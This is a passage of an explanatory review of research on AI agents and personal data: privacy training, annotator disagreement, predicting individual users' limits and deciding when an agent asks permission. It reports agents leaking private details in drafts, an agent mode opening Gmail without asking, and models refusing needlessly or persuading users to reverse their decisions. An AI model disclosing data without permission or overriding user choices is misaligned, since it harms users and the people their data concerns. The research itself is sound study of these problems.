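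*PrivacyAlign* describes the trained Nemotron as within reach of leading commercial models. That is fair for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which avoided both errors in 35.4% of responses, but GPT-5.5 did so about twice as often as Nemotron. Two-thirds of Nemotron's responses still contained at least one of the errors. The leak rates are higher than in ordinary use because the researchers selected tasks on which agents leak.

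Nemotron also improved on tests from other researchers. On PrivacyLens, its leak rate fell from 49.3% to 38.3%, and its helpfulness rose from 1.91 to 2.06 out of 3. The two Qwen models' leak rates on that test fell by only about two percentage points. On CIMemories, which tests what assistants reveal from stored memories, Nemotron's improper disclosures fell from 33.4% to 25.4%, and the share of relevant details it included rose from 32.6% to 35.6%. These results show that the training carries over to new tasks, but not that people would approve of the responses, because language models wrote the answers for both tests.

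AI judges also scored the main test, this time with the annotations in view. The annotations raised average agreement between pairs of leading judges from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks, and from 0.25 to 0.44 on omissions. Some of this increase must come from the judges reading the same comments. A better check compares the judges with the researchers' careful answers on 30 pairs. When judges saw annotations of the other draft only, their average kappa with these answers on leaks rose from 0.45 to 0.54. The recruited annotators' majority answer reached 0.62. The annotations made the judges more accurate by the researchers' standard, but the answers of a few researchers cannot settle cases on which the public is divided.

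### What happens to minority views

If one person in five objects to a disclosure that the other four would accept, there is a 64% chance that neither of two annotators objects (0.8²), leaving no sign in the data that anyone would. There is a 4% chance that both object, which makes the minority view look unanimous. In the remaining 32% of cases they split, and a third annotator accepts the disclosure four times in five. The majority's view therefore prevails in about 90% of cases (0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8), most of them with no recorded dissent.

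Some views may be lost before annotation begins. If a disclosure troubles a religious minority but none of the three models flags it, annotators will see it only if one of the drafts also contains a leak that all three models flag. *PrivacyAlign* argues that human judgment helps to define privacy violations, but people could judge only the cases selected by models.

The annotators were not typical of the public either. They came from more than 20 countries, but all had a degree and spoke fluent English. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) notes that people with the most relevant experience for a judgment may be scarce on platforms that recruit annotators, in which case a majority vote overrules them.

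The judge with annotations handles recorded disagreement better than a vote would. It receives each annotator's answers and reasons separately, so its score may change if one annotator explains that a detail could reveal someone's immigration status. But it still gives a single score, and the agent is trained on that score without receiving the explanation.

The reward model averages the annotators' preferences on the scale from −2 to +2, so a sharp split can look like a tie. Strong preferences count more than weak ones, so a minority can outweigh a majority. If three people slightly prefer sharing (+1) and two clearly prefer withholding (−2), the average is (3 − 4) / 5 = −0.2, which favors withholding. That can be reasonable if the two have more to lose, but the scale measures only how much better they think one draft is than the other.

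For leaks, the reward model's training target is the share of annotators who marked one, but the model can answer only "yes" (1) or "no" (0). If three in five annotators marked a leak, "yes" is always the better answer because it is closer to 0.6. Similarly, when the reward even slightly favours withholding, training pushes the agent to withhold in all similar cases, rather than in 60% of them. The researchers acknowledge that a single reward can hide legitimate disagreement and cannot exactly match any one user's preferences.

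### Training on the full spread of answers

Instead of learning a verdict, a model can learn what share of people hold each view. Suppose three of five annotators mark a leak, and let q be the probability of a leak that the model predicts. Training on the majority label minimises −ln q, which is lowest when q is 1. Training on the spread of answers, often called a soft label, minimises

−(0.6 × ln q + 0.4 × ln(1 − q))

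which is lowest when q is 0.6. The model then gives different answers for a draft that everyone considers a leak and one that divides people.

Most research on this method is about subjects other than personal information. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024) describes earlier models that performed better when trained on soft labels but still reduced their output to a single label. This reduction discards the estimate of how many people disagree.

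*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) tests the value of training on the full spread of answers more directly, using ratings of how severe cyberbullying is. It compares two models that differ only in whether they learned from the majority label or from all the answers, and a third that learned from the majority label and had its probabilities adjusted afterwards. It scores the models on how often they match the majority and how closely their predictions follow the actual spread of answers. A privacy study would need both measures, because a model can pick the majority's answer every time and still be badly wrong about how many people object.

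Other researchers predict each annotator's answers separately. According to *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022), a model of this kind did at least as well as models trained on majority votes, but the method becomes impractical with thousands of annotators. PrivacyAlign's annotators judged only about six pairs each, which is very little data for learning one person's views. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) instead predicts people's ratings from demographic information and survey answers about their online preferences.

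None of the privacy training schemes described here teaches an agent the full spread of opinion. PrivacyAlign's data could be a starting point because it records each person's answers separately. Two or three answers are weak evidence of opinion on one draft, but a model can learn from many similar drafts at once. Testing the model's estimates would take more answers per draft. Meisenbacher and colleagues collected about 55 ratings per text, which would be enough for a rough check, but at that rate 3,516 annotations would cover only 64 pairs.

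An agent that had learned how people's judgments are split should not imitate that split. If 60% of people want a detail withheld, an agent that withholds it at random 60% of the time gives 48% of people the wrong result (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), compared with 40% if it always withholds. A developer could instead use the estimated split to require 80% acceptance before the agent shares anything, or to have it ask the user when opinion is close to even. The estimate would not show whether a particular user wants the detail withheld.

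## Predicting one person's limits

When people disagree about what is sensitive, a system could predict a particular user's view from a profile of general facts, such as the user's age, experience with AI and stated views on privacy. It could also use a record of what the user has agreed or refused to share before. To test either method, researchers hide some of a person's answers to privacy questions, ask a language model to predict them, and count how often it is right.

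### Predicting from a profile

*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested profiles on 1,000 people, 200 from each of five earlier studies. One was the survey of ChatGPT users by Tran and colleagues. The others covered medical chatbots in China, permissions for AI agents, chatbots in group chats, and how often people tell chatbots personal details. *PrivacySim* used seven or ten answers from each person, 9,400 in total.

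A profile had up to three parts:

- demographics, such as age and education, which only three of the studies had released
- previous experience, such as how often the person uses AI and for what
- privacy attitudes, such as whether it bothers them when companies ask for personal information

Nine models received these profiles and had to fill in the questionnaires as each person would. One ChatGPT user shows why this is hard. They rated the importance of privacy at 100 out of 100 and their trust in websites at 0, but their concern about ChatGPT conversations at only 19. They paid for ChatGPT and discussed their health and finances with it every day. A model could reasonably predict either strict or relaxed answers from this profile.

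The studies used different answer scales, so Flemings and Annavaram counted a prediction as correct if it was close enough to the real answer:

|prediction − answer| ≤ 0.15 × length of the scale

On a scale from 0 to 100, a prediction counted as correct if it was within 15 points of the actual answer. The same tolerance on a five-point scale coded from 0 to 4 is 0.6, so only an exact match counted. Random answers would score between about 20% and 23%.

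A profile of each person's experience and attitudes raised the score of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, by only about four percentage points, from 36.3% to 40.4%. Without the profile, the model treated each person as an average user.

The table compares Gemini's results with a simple rule that predicts the most common answer to each question for everybody.

| Study | Gemini 3.1 Pro with a profile | Most common answer |
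|---|---|---|
| Permissions for AI agents | 42.7% | 54.0% |
| Chatbots in group chats | 36.4% | 37.4% |
| Uses of ChatGPT conversations | 41.8% | 55.6% |
| Personal details told to chatbots | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| Medical chatbots | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| Average | 40.4% | 48.8% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the rule depends on the participants' real answers to the same questions, and the models saw none of these. But a developer who can afford a survey would have done better by asking a few hundred people and predicting the most common answer for everyone than by using the best model with a profile, although the predictions would still have been wrong about half the time.

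The four-point gain also depends on counting near misses as wrong. When Flemings and Annavaram widened the tolerance to 25% of the scale, which counts a neighbouring answer on a five-point scale as correct, Gemini scored 62.7% with a profile and 62.3% without one. With a tolerance of half the scale, it did worse with the profile (83.9% against 85.9%). The profile made Gemini exactly right more often but also made very large errors slightly more common. For an agent deciding whether to send something, predicting "completely acceptable" for someone who finds it unacceptable is much worse than predicting "somewhat acceptable" for someone who is neutral.

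Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Qwen3.5 scored 37.0% with 27 billion parameters and 37.3% with 122 billion, and the small version of GPT-5.4 scored 1.3 points below the full one. Telling models to reason with established theories of privacy decisions, for example by weighing benefits against risks, did not clearly help either. The most likely reason is that the profiles lacked the necessary information, which a more capable model cannot supply.

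Accuracy also varied between groups of users. For people with strong privacy concerns and moderate experience of AI, the profile raised average accuracy across four leading models from 33.9% to 42.4%. For experienced users with few concerns, it rose only from 35.4% to 36.5%. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that models treat heavy use of AI as a sign of willingness to share data with it, when these users may be more restrictive. Sorting people by concern alone, as Westin's grouping largely does, would hide this difference.

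### The privacy paradox

Demographics helped least of the three parts of the profile. Attitudes alone were often less useful than experience alone, which Flemings and Annavaram attribute to the privacy paradox, the mismatch between what people say about privacy and what they share. But the differences between the two were small. Gemini 3 Flash scored 38.6% with attitudes and 39.3% with experience, while Gemma 4 31B did slightly better with attitudes.

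*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) argues that people cannot make a sound decision when they don't know how a company will use their data or what harm could result. The paradox therefore need not mean that they are indifferent to privacy.

People may also misjudge how much they share. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a study of chatbots that interview people, found that how much participants thought they had disclosed did not match the personal details that software detected in their answers. Someone could be concerned about privacy and still reveal a lot by accident.

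A simpler reason general attitudes predict badly is that most people express similar ones. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, agreement that privacy is important averaged 88.7 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 15.1. An answer that nearly everyone gives cannot explain why people differ on other questions. A more specific question, about privacy concerns over ChatGPT conversations, averaged 63.6 with a standard deviation of 27.9, so it distinguishes between people much better.

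The result is also weaker evidence of a paradox than it seems, because most of the "behaviour" consists of opinions about hypothetical situations. Only one of the five studies asked how often people share particular details, and it relied on their own reports. In the study of group chats, the "attitudes" were beliefs about which data a chatbot can access, and one of the answers to predict was whether such chatbots would raise the person's privacy concerns, so the models were predicting an attitude from a belief about technology. The results do show that general statements are a poor guide to specific judgments, whether or not people act on those judgments.

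### Nine ways to pass on one piece of news

A person's limits can also be predicted from a record of their past decisions, without relying on general statements. *CIDER* tests this approach with 169 people, who each judged eight to ten scenarios from a set of 60. The scenarios come from PrivacyLens, and all involve sharing that violates a privacy norm. Each participant judged all their scenarios from the same position, as the sender, the data subject or the recipient. About half read that the sender was using an AI assistant.

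In one scenario, Emily has survived violence by a partner and started a new daily routine, and a friend writes to a mutual friend about the routine. Participants saw nine versions of the message and answered yes or no to each. Three described the routine only as healthier. Three mentioned morning jogs, a support meeting and therapy, and the other three also named the support centre and said the jogs were in the park. At each level of detail, one version referred to her as "a friend of mine", one as "our close friend" and one as "Emily".

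The table shows how often participants accepted each kind of version, averaged over all 60 scenarios.

| Level of detail | Not identifiable ("a friend of mine") | Partly identifiable ("our close friend") | Identifiable ("Emily") |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 73.76% | 56.91% | 36.73% |
| Some detail | 67.64% | 51.03% | 33.33% |
| Full detail | 55.94% | 44.42% | 29.21% |

Identifying the person lowered acceptance about twice as much as adding full detail. Participants accepted a fully detailed anonymous message more often than a vague one that named the person. An assistant that shortens a message but keeps the name would therefore leave in what participants objected to more.

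The instructions probably strengthened this pattern. They told participants to judge the messages by detail and identifiability, and a check question confirmed that they understood this. In real life, Emily might care more about whether the recipient is still in touch with her former partner. A mutual friend might also work out who "a friend of mine" is.

Overall, participants accepted 49.89% of the versions, so a system that followed the norm and refused every time would have been wrong about half the time.

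Two people who judged the same scenario from the same position agreed on 59% of the versions, on average. One person's answers to two different scenarios agreed on 64%. Both figures are low, since unrelated answers would agree about 54% of the time, based on the acceptance rates in the table. People were somewhat consistent, but all 169 participants drew the line differently in at least two scenarios.

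### Learning from six past scenarios

*CIDER* gave 12 models a participant's answers to up to six scenarios and asked them to predict that person's nine answers to a new one. Six scenarios require 54 yes-or-no answers, which is a lot to ask of a new user. The models received the earlier answers alone, with labels such as "general, not identifiable", or with the full text of each scenario and message.

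| Model | No history | Answers only | Answers and labels | Answers and full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.87% | 65.86% | 68.69% | 72.45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.57% | 66.64% | 69.41% | 71.98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.70% | 61.77% | 66.18% | 68.29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.57% | 56.61% | 62.97% | 63.41% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 51.23% | 52.06% | 62.69% | 61.61% |

A simple rule that accepts the five versions most participants accepted, and refuses the other four, would be right about 62.4% of the time. GPT-5.4 did no better than this without a history. Its accuracy rose with more past scenarios, though the improvement slowed as the history grew. It reached 65.37% with one scenario, 71.07% with four and 72.45% with six, which is ten points better than the rule.

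GPT-5.4 gained almost four points when it read the full text instead of labels, so it was probably learning which situations a person objects to. Ministral did better with labels, which suggests that it mostly learned how much detail and identification the person tolerates.

The researchers also compared GPT-5.4's predictions with the average answers of other people who judged the same scenario from the same position. GPT-5.4 was closer to the person's real answers in 68% of cases. That figure overstates its advantage, because an average such as 0.75 can never match a yes (1) or a no (0). If three in four people accept a version, predicting 0.75 for everybody gives an average error of 0.375, while predicting yes gives 0.25. Only about five people had judged each case, so the averages were also based on very few answers.

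### Which mistakes grow

A model's overall accuracy can rise even as one kind of error becomes more common. An agent that relies on the model makes an unwanted disclosure if the model wrongly predicts that someone would accept a message, and withholds information needlessly if it wrongly predicts refusal. The table shows both errors before and after the models received six past scenarios with full text. The first percentage in each row is out of the people who refused that version, and the second is out of those who accepted it.

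| Version and model | Wrongly predicted acceptance | Wrongly predicted refusal |
|---|---|---|
| General, not identifiable: GPT-5.4 | 80% → 57% | 15% → 13% |
| General, not identifiable: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% → 66% | 27% → 10% |
| General, not identifiable: Qwen3.5-9B | 48% → 74% | 47% → 17% |
| Full detail, identifiable: GPT-5.4 | 2% → 10% | 91% → 55% |
| Full detail, identifiable: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% → 7% | 70% → 59% |
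| Full detail, identifiable: Qwen3.5-9B | 27% → 3% | 56% → 80% |

When given a history, Qwen accepted more of the vague, anonymous messages and refused more of the detailed, named ones. This matches what most people want, so its accuracy rose, but it did worse for people who object even to vague messages and for those who are happy with detailed ones. Many other models changed in the same way. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced both kinds of error for all nine versions.

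Whether Qwen's change is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is. Of every 100 people who see the vague, anonymous version, about 26 refuse and 74 accept. The history adds about 7 unwanted disclosures (26% of 26) and prevents about 22 cases of needless withholding (30% of 74). If an unwanted disclosure is more than about 3.2 times as bad as needless withholding, Qwen did more harm on this version with the history than without it.

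The researchers also examined 433 cases in which a model with six past scenarios got all nine answers wrong. In 261 of them, the person accepted every version and the model predicted that they would refuse every one. The opposite happened in 64 cases, and the other 108 contained both errors. The models' explanations suggested four causes:

- They assumed that people are comfortable sharing information about themselves. GPT-5.4 predicted that one participant would accept every message in which a bank manager tells coworkers about his own investments, but the participant refused them all.
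- They put a norm ahead of the person's record. GPT-5.4 expected another participant to refuse every message in which a coach tells a close friend about an athlete's knee injury, because coaches have a duty of confidentiality. The participant accepted them all.
- They continued a pattern. If someone had mostly said yes, the model predicted yes again without considering the new situation.
- They turned the record into a crude rule, such as that this person accepts anything from a trusted sender.

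All four explanations sound reasonable, so a user who read one would have little reason to suspect that the prediction was wrong.

### Turning decisions into a written description

A record of every past decision soon becomes long and hard for a user to check. Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, developed a method called Narriva that condenses the record into a short description of the person, or persona. It works in five steps:

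1. A model reads a person's past answers and writes five different descriptions of how they decide.
2. A second model tries to answer the same questions from each description alone.
3. The program keeps the description that reproduces the most answers.
4. A model lists that description's mistakes and suggests corrections, and the first model writes five new versions.
5. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if a description reproduces every answer.

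The second model then uses the best description to predict answers that were not used to write it. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds.

The highest accuracy, up to 87%, came from a survey about smart home assistants. Each person had answered about 144 questions on whether the assistant could share a type of data with a particular recipient. Fawaz and colleagues dropped the neutral answers and grouped the rest as acceptable or unacceptable. Predictions based on the descriptions were about as accurate as those based on the full list of answers, although the descriptions were only about a twentieth as long.

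When the researchers wrote the descriptions from general attitudes instead, accuracy on the same survey fell from 87% to 67%. That comparison gave past decisions an advantage, since each person had given about 116 answers on sharing but only 16 on attitudes. A survey about biometric data is a better test because it had more answers on attitudes than on sharing. Descriptions based on 12 sharing decisions predicted correctly 63% of the time, while those based on 62 attitude answers did so only 50% of the time. This is the strongest evidence here that decisions predict better than attitudes, because both methods predicted the same kind of decision for the same people.

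The method predicted answers to some questions much more accurately than others. Nearly everyone objected to the assistant sharing a home's thermostat history with an entertainment app, and the method predicted 50 of 54 answers correctly. Some people find sharing sleeping hours with a health app useful, while others find it intrusive, and the method predicted only 41 of 58 answers to that question correctly.

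The method's accuracy also varied from person to person. In a Pew survey, it was right 83% of the time about someone who clearly separated very sensitive data, such as health records, from less sensitive data, such as birth dates. It was right only 50% of the time about someone who avoided social media but often searched for their own name online, and who switched between real names and pseudonyms. Fawaz and colleagues call these practices inconsistent, but the practices may make sense to the person, since someone who fears exposure has good reason to check what others can find.

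### Why 40%, 72% and 87% cannot be ranked

The three main results come from different tasks and scoring methods, so they don't show that Narriva is twice as good as a profile. In this invented example, a model predicts ten answers on a scale from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 5 ("completely acceptable").

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
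| Prediction | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Four of the ten predictions match exactly, so the model scores 40%. If the researchers drop the two neutral answers and check only whether each prediction is on the right side of the scale, seven of the remaining eight count as correct, and the same predictions score 87.5%.

Accuracy also depends on how much people agree. On the thermostat question, 47 of 54 people objected, so a program that predicted an objection from everyone would be right 87% of the time without knowing anything about them. *CIDER* is harder in this respect, since participants said yes almost exactly half the time.

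The records also differed. Narriva's description of a smart-assistant user drew on more than 100 answers to questions almost identical to those it was tested on, whereas GPT-5.4 had to apply six past scenarios to a situation that might have little in common with them. It is more informative to compare each method with a non-personalised prediction on the same questions. Personalisation added 4 points for Gemini with a profile, nearly 11 for GPT-5.4 with six scenarios, and between 6 and 17 for Narriva, depending on the survey. These gains suggest that past decisions are more useful than a profile, but they still come from different people and questions.

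### What a preference record costs

A record of what someone wants to keep private is itself private. GPT-5.4 predicted best when it had the full text of earlier messages. In *CIDER* those messages are invented, but a real record could contain a brother's medication or a friend's HIV diagnosis, and the user's decision about whether to mention it. Keeping only labels such as "full detail, identifiable" would remove these secrets but lower GPT-5.4's accuracy by about four points.

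A written description leaves out most individual events, and the user can read and edit it, but it can be just as revealing. Fawaz and colleagues quote one description of someone who refuses to let a partner see their ride-sharing addresses. A partner who read it would know to ask about them. Fawaz and colleagues also suggest that users could carry their description from one assistant to another, which would save them from starting again but give more companies a copy.

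Keeping the record on the user's own device would reduce this risk, but small models predict worse. Given six scenarios in full, Qwen3.5-9B was right 63.41% of the time, nine percentage points below GPT-5.4 and only slightly better than GPT-5.4 with no history. In *CIDER*, asking Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, to reason step by step did not help. These models date from early 2026 or before, so the gap may be smaller now. Until it closes, the user has to choose between worse predictions and sending a list of sensitive decisions to another company.

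Preferences also change, but the participants in CIDER gave all their answers in a single session. Someone who hid a pregnancy in March may be telling everybody by June, so an agent that relied on the old decision would withhold the news needlessly. After a divorce, an agent that relied on old preferences could tell a former spouse things the person no longer wants to share with them.

Fawaz and colleagues looked for signs of such changes in Pew surveys from 2014, 2019 and 2023, each of which sampled different Americans. They measured how much the predicted distribution of answers overlapped with the real one, with 1 meaning the two were identical. Descriptions based on behaviour in 2019 predicted the 2023 answers as well as descriptions from 2023 did (both 0.78), while those from 2014 reached only 0.68. The researchers attribute this drop to changes in technology and behaviour over nine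 years. But each 2014 description used only four or five answers about behaviour, compared with 11 or 12 in 2019, so the older descriptions may have contained too little information. Descriptions based on attitudes in 2014 did better, at 0.81, which suggests that general attitudes may last longer even though they predict individual decisions less well.

An accurate prediction can also repeat a mistake. Some people in these surveys shared data because they felt they had no control over it or were tired of refusing, and others misunderstood what their settings did. A model that reproduces their choices scores well, but Fawaz and colleagues point out that this may not serve those people's interests. The errors could also reinforce themselves. If an agent shares something because the user once clicked "accept" without reading, and the user never notices, the agent may record the lack of complaint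 as a second decision in favour of sharing.

Finally, the record covers only the user's preferences. A model could perfectly predict whether Emily's friend is willing to write about Emily's therapy and still have no information about whether Emily minds.

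## When the system should ask the user

An AI agent that cannot predict whether the user would share a detail can ask them. A correct answer keeps the agent from sharing the detail against the user's wishes or withholding it needlessly, but every question interrupts the user, and people who get too many questions stop reading them.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Let p be the chance that the user would accept a disclosure. As before, L is the cost of an unwanted disclosure and B the cost of needless withholding. An agent that doesn't ask expects to lose (1 − p) × L by sharing and p × B by withholding, so it should choose whichever is smaller. If a question costs c and the user answers it correctly, asking pays when

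c < min((1 − p) × L, p × B)

Suppose needless withholding costs 1 unit, an unwanted disclosure 4 and a question 0.2.

| Chance that the user accepts | Expected loss from sharing | Expected loss from withholding | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 1.04 | 0.74 | Ask |
| 98% | 0.08 | 0.98 | Share without asking |

With these values, asking is the best choice whenever p is between 20% and 95%. The agent needs 95% confidence to share without asking but only 80% to withhold, because an unwanted disclosure is worse than needlessly withholding information. If the burden of a question were greater than L × B / (L + B), which is 0.8 units here, asking would never be the best choice.

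*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a more general version of this formula, in which a question has no value as information if the answer would not change what the agent does. For example, an agent that would withhold a password regardless of the user's answer has no reason to ask whether to share it.

The burden a question places on the user is hard to measure, and time is one part of it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who had to approve or refuse each of an agent's 18 actions took 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds per action. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would take up 26 minutes of its user's day. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) also considers how demanding and how avoidable each question is, and tests agents that have a limit on interruptions.

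Each question can also make the next one less useful, which researchers call permission fatigue or approval fatigue. The formula leaves this out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had switched on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command without explaining how it would affect the files.

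Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended towards one of two extremes. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval every time an action needed permission, and users could not approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. In three research designs that aim for a middle course, the system decides the clear cases and asks the user about the rest.

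### Learning from the user and from similar people

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. (This is a different team from the one that studied GPT-5's drafts.) Participants saw data requests, such as one from a tax tool for a social security number, and chose from four answers: always share, share but ask me next time, don't share but ask me next time, and never share.

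The researchers then built a predictor with two parts. A language model takes in a person's past answers and facts such as age and trust in AI. A second program uses collaborative filtering, the method online shops use to recommend products, to predict the person's choices from those of people with similar answers. The language model also receives the second program's most confident predictions, then makes the final decision and gives a confidence level for it.

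| What the predictor decides | Share of requests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every request | 100% | 85.1% |
| Only requests where it is confident | 25.9% | 94.4% |
| Only requests where the second program alone is confident | 27.3% | 95.8% |

The 94.4% accuracy therefore applies to about a quarter of requests, and the agent would have to ask the user about the rest. Judging from the overall accuracy, the predictor would have been right on about 82% of those. The second program did slightly better on confident cases without the language model, but it cannot handle types of data it has never seen.

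Without any past answers from the user, the full predictor was right 66.9% of the time, less often than a rule that always shared, which would have been right 69.3% of the time. With answers about one to four earlier tasks, the predictor was right 77.7% of the time.

Wu, Yang and colleagues also scored predictions only against "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 44% of answers on average. In the rest, participants said they wanted the assistant to ask again next time. The test therefore measured how well the predictor reproduces firm decisions, but not whether it can recognise when someone wants to be asked.

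Wu, Yang and colleagues also report that participants often had similar preferences. About 70% of pairs who saw the same requests gave similar answers for at least 60% of the data types. This doesn't necessarily contradict the wide disagreement in other studies, because participants accepted roughly four requests in five. If each participant had an 80% chance of accepting any request, regardless of what it was about, two people would still have agreed 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

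The agreement was also mostly about harmless details. The second column below, calculated from the published standard deviations, shows how often two people would give different answers.

| Data type | Two people differ | Predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 6% | 100% |
| Relationship preferences | 9% | 98.1% |
| Travel destination | 13% | 95.5% |
| Travel itinerary | 47% | 75.9% |
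| Driver's licence number | 48% | 71.4% |
| Employment details | 50% | 63.6% |
| Payment method details | 46% | 59.1% |

Participants were split almost evenly on the last four types, so the two findings are compatible. The predictor is accurate mainly where people agree, as they do about their hobbies. It is least useful for information such as payment details, where people disagree and a mistake would be most serious.

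### Acting only on what an earlier decision implies

Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter test in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*. Their system, ARIEL, decides a request only if one of the user's earlier decisions implies the answer.

A language model first ranks data types from least to most sensitive for each user, and ranks senders, recipients and transmission principles in a similar way. It relies on the user's own decisions where it can. If someone shares a detail with parents but not with friends, for example, parents rank as more trusted. General expectations fill the gaps. When a request arrives, ARIEL looks for earlier ones that differ from it in at most one of the five parameters, and applies two rules:

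- If the user approved a riskier request, approve this one.
- If the user refused a safer request, refuse this one.

When earlier decisions point in different directions, the majority wins. If there is a tie, or no earlier decision applies, ARIEL asks the user.

The first row of the table is the researchers' example, in which a bank needs a social security number to open a current account. The other rows follow from the same rules.

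| Earlier decision | New request from the same bank | ARIEL's response |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the full number | Part of the number | Share |
| Refused part of the number | The full number | Withhold |
| Approved part of the number | The full number | Ask |
| Refused the full number | Part of the number | Ask |

If a landlord asked for part of the number to check a tenant's credit, ARIEL would also ask the user, because the recipient, purpose and type of data would all differ from those in the bank's earlier request.

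Both rules depend on the quality of the ranking. They also apply when two items are on the same level, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking of data types for one user had only six levels. If the full and partial numbers shared a level, approving the partial number would count as approving the full one, and the third row would change from "ask" to "share". A single ranking also can't represent someone who considers their income more sensitive than their social security number with a parent, but less sensitive with a friend.

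Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two older surveys, one about smart home assistants (5,000 requests to decide) and one about student records (3,020). ARIEL used 60 earlier decisions from each person. They compared it with a language model that was given the same 60 decisions and had to answer every request. The error rates below are calculated from the published F1 scores.

| Survey and model | Requests ARIEL passed to the user | ARIEL's errors on the rest | Plain model's errors on the rest | Plain model's errors on the requests ARIEL passed on |
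|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 8% | 8% | 25% |
| Smart home, GPT-5 | 24% | 8% | 8% | 27% |
| Student records, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 14% | 17% | 32% |
| Student records, GPT-5 | 47% | 13% | 14% | 28% |

On the requests it decided, ARIEL was at most three points better than the plain model. Its strength is in choosing what to ask the user about, since the plain model made two to three times as many errors on the requests ARIEL referred to the user as on those it decided. Flemings and colleagues' main result, a 40.6% reduction in error on approvals, mostly reflects this selection. It compares ARIEL's score on the 53% of student-record requests it decided with GPT-5's score on nearly all of them. When both are scored on the requests ARIEL decided, the reduction is about 16%.

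Selection is still valuable, because language models are poor at noticing when they should ask. In one version of the test, GPT-5 could also answer "undetermined", but it did so for only about 2% of requests. Giving a model more of the user's history may make the problem worse. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, agents with more history stopped asking questions that the history already answered. But one model, Qwen3.8-27B, also asked about fewer of the things that only the user could tell it (21.2% of them, down from 33.6%).

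Of the 20 ARIEL mistakes the researchers examined, ten came from a wrong ranking, often because a recipient such as "housemates" appeared only once or twice in the user's history. Five came from placing an item on the wrong level, and five from users who contradicted themselves. For example, one user refused to share bank details with a finance app for making transactions, then agreed to share them for no stated purpose, so ARIEL got the second decision wrong even though it had correctly followed the first.

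### Following a short statement

New users could write a short statement of their preferences instead of making 60 decisions first. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 people in the US and UK to describe their preferences in their own words, which took a median of about eight minutes. Together, they also made 14,682 decisions about whether phone apps could use things like their camera, contacts or location.

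Six language models that were given no statement from the user matched the majority's decision on 75% to 86% of the 111 tasks, with GPT-4.1 scoring highest. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 80% of tasks but with only 66.5% of individual decisions. The table shows the results for two models that also read the user's statement.

| Model | Agreed with the user | Allowed what the user refused | Refused what the user allowed |
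|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no statement | 66.5% | 16.4% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o, with statement | 70.4% | 10.4% | 19.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3, no statement | 67.4% | 10.1% | 22.5% |
| Mistral Medium 3, with statement | 69.9% | 6.4% | 23.7% |

If wrongly allowing access counts as four times as bad as wrongly refusing it, GPT-4o's statements reduced the weighted total of errors by about a quarter, although agreement rose by only four points.

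Individual results varied widely around the averages. Agreement rose by 54.6 points for one user and fell by 33.3 for another. Groschupp and colleagues examined the ten people who gained most and the ten who lost most. Those who gained had written firm statements, such as that they grant apps every permission, and then acted on them. Of those who lost, some had written equally firm statements but done the opposite, while others had written balanced statements and made mixed decisions. Longer statements helped slightly, but whether people filled in a form or talked to a chatbot made no clear difference.

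A permissive statement can also weaken protection. On requests that the researchers considered unnecessary, such as those unrelated to what the app does, Mistral allowed access against the user's decision 4.4% of the time without a statement and 8.8% of the time with one.

The researchers also tested when GPT-4o should leave a decision to the user. One setting required 100% confidence to allow access and 50% to refuse it. With this setting, the model handled 64% of cases and never allowed anything the user had refused, but in 30% of those cases it refused something the user had allowed. The published error rates also imply that the model refused about 65% of all requests (56 − 10.4 + 19.2, where 56% is the share that users refused). That is almost the same as the share it handled, so this setting probably automates little besides refusals.

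The user's first answer may not always be the right one to match. Participants saw the model's reasons for some decisions, including 611 where one side had allowed access and the other had refused. After reading the reasons, they agreed with the model in 49% of these 611 cases. They agreed more often when the model had refused something they had allowed (60%) than when it had allowed something they had refused (27%). Either the reasons reminded them of something they had missed or the model was simply persuasive, and Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which from their data.

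### Whether people notice a leak

All three designs leave the hard cases to the user. This helps only if users notice what they are approving.

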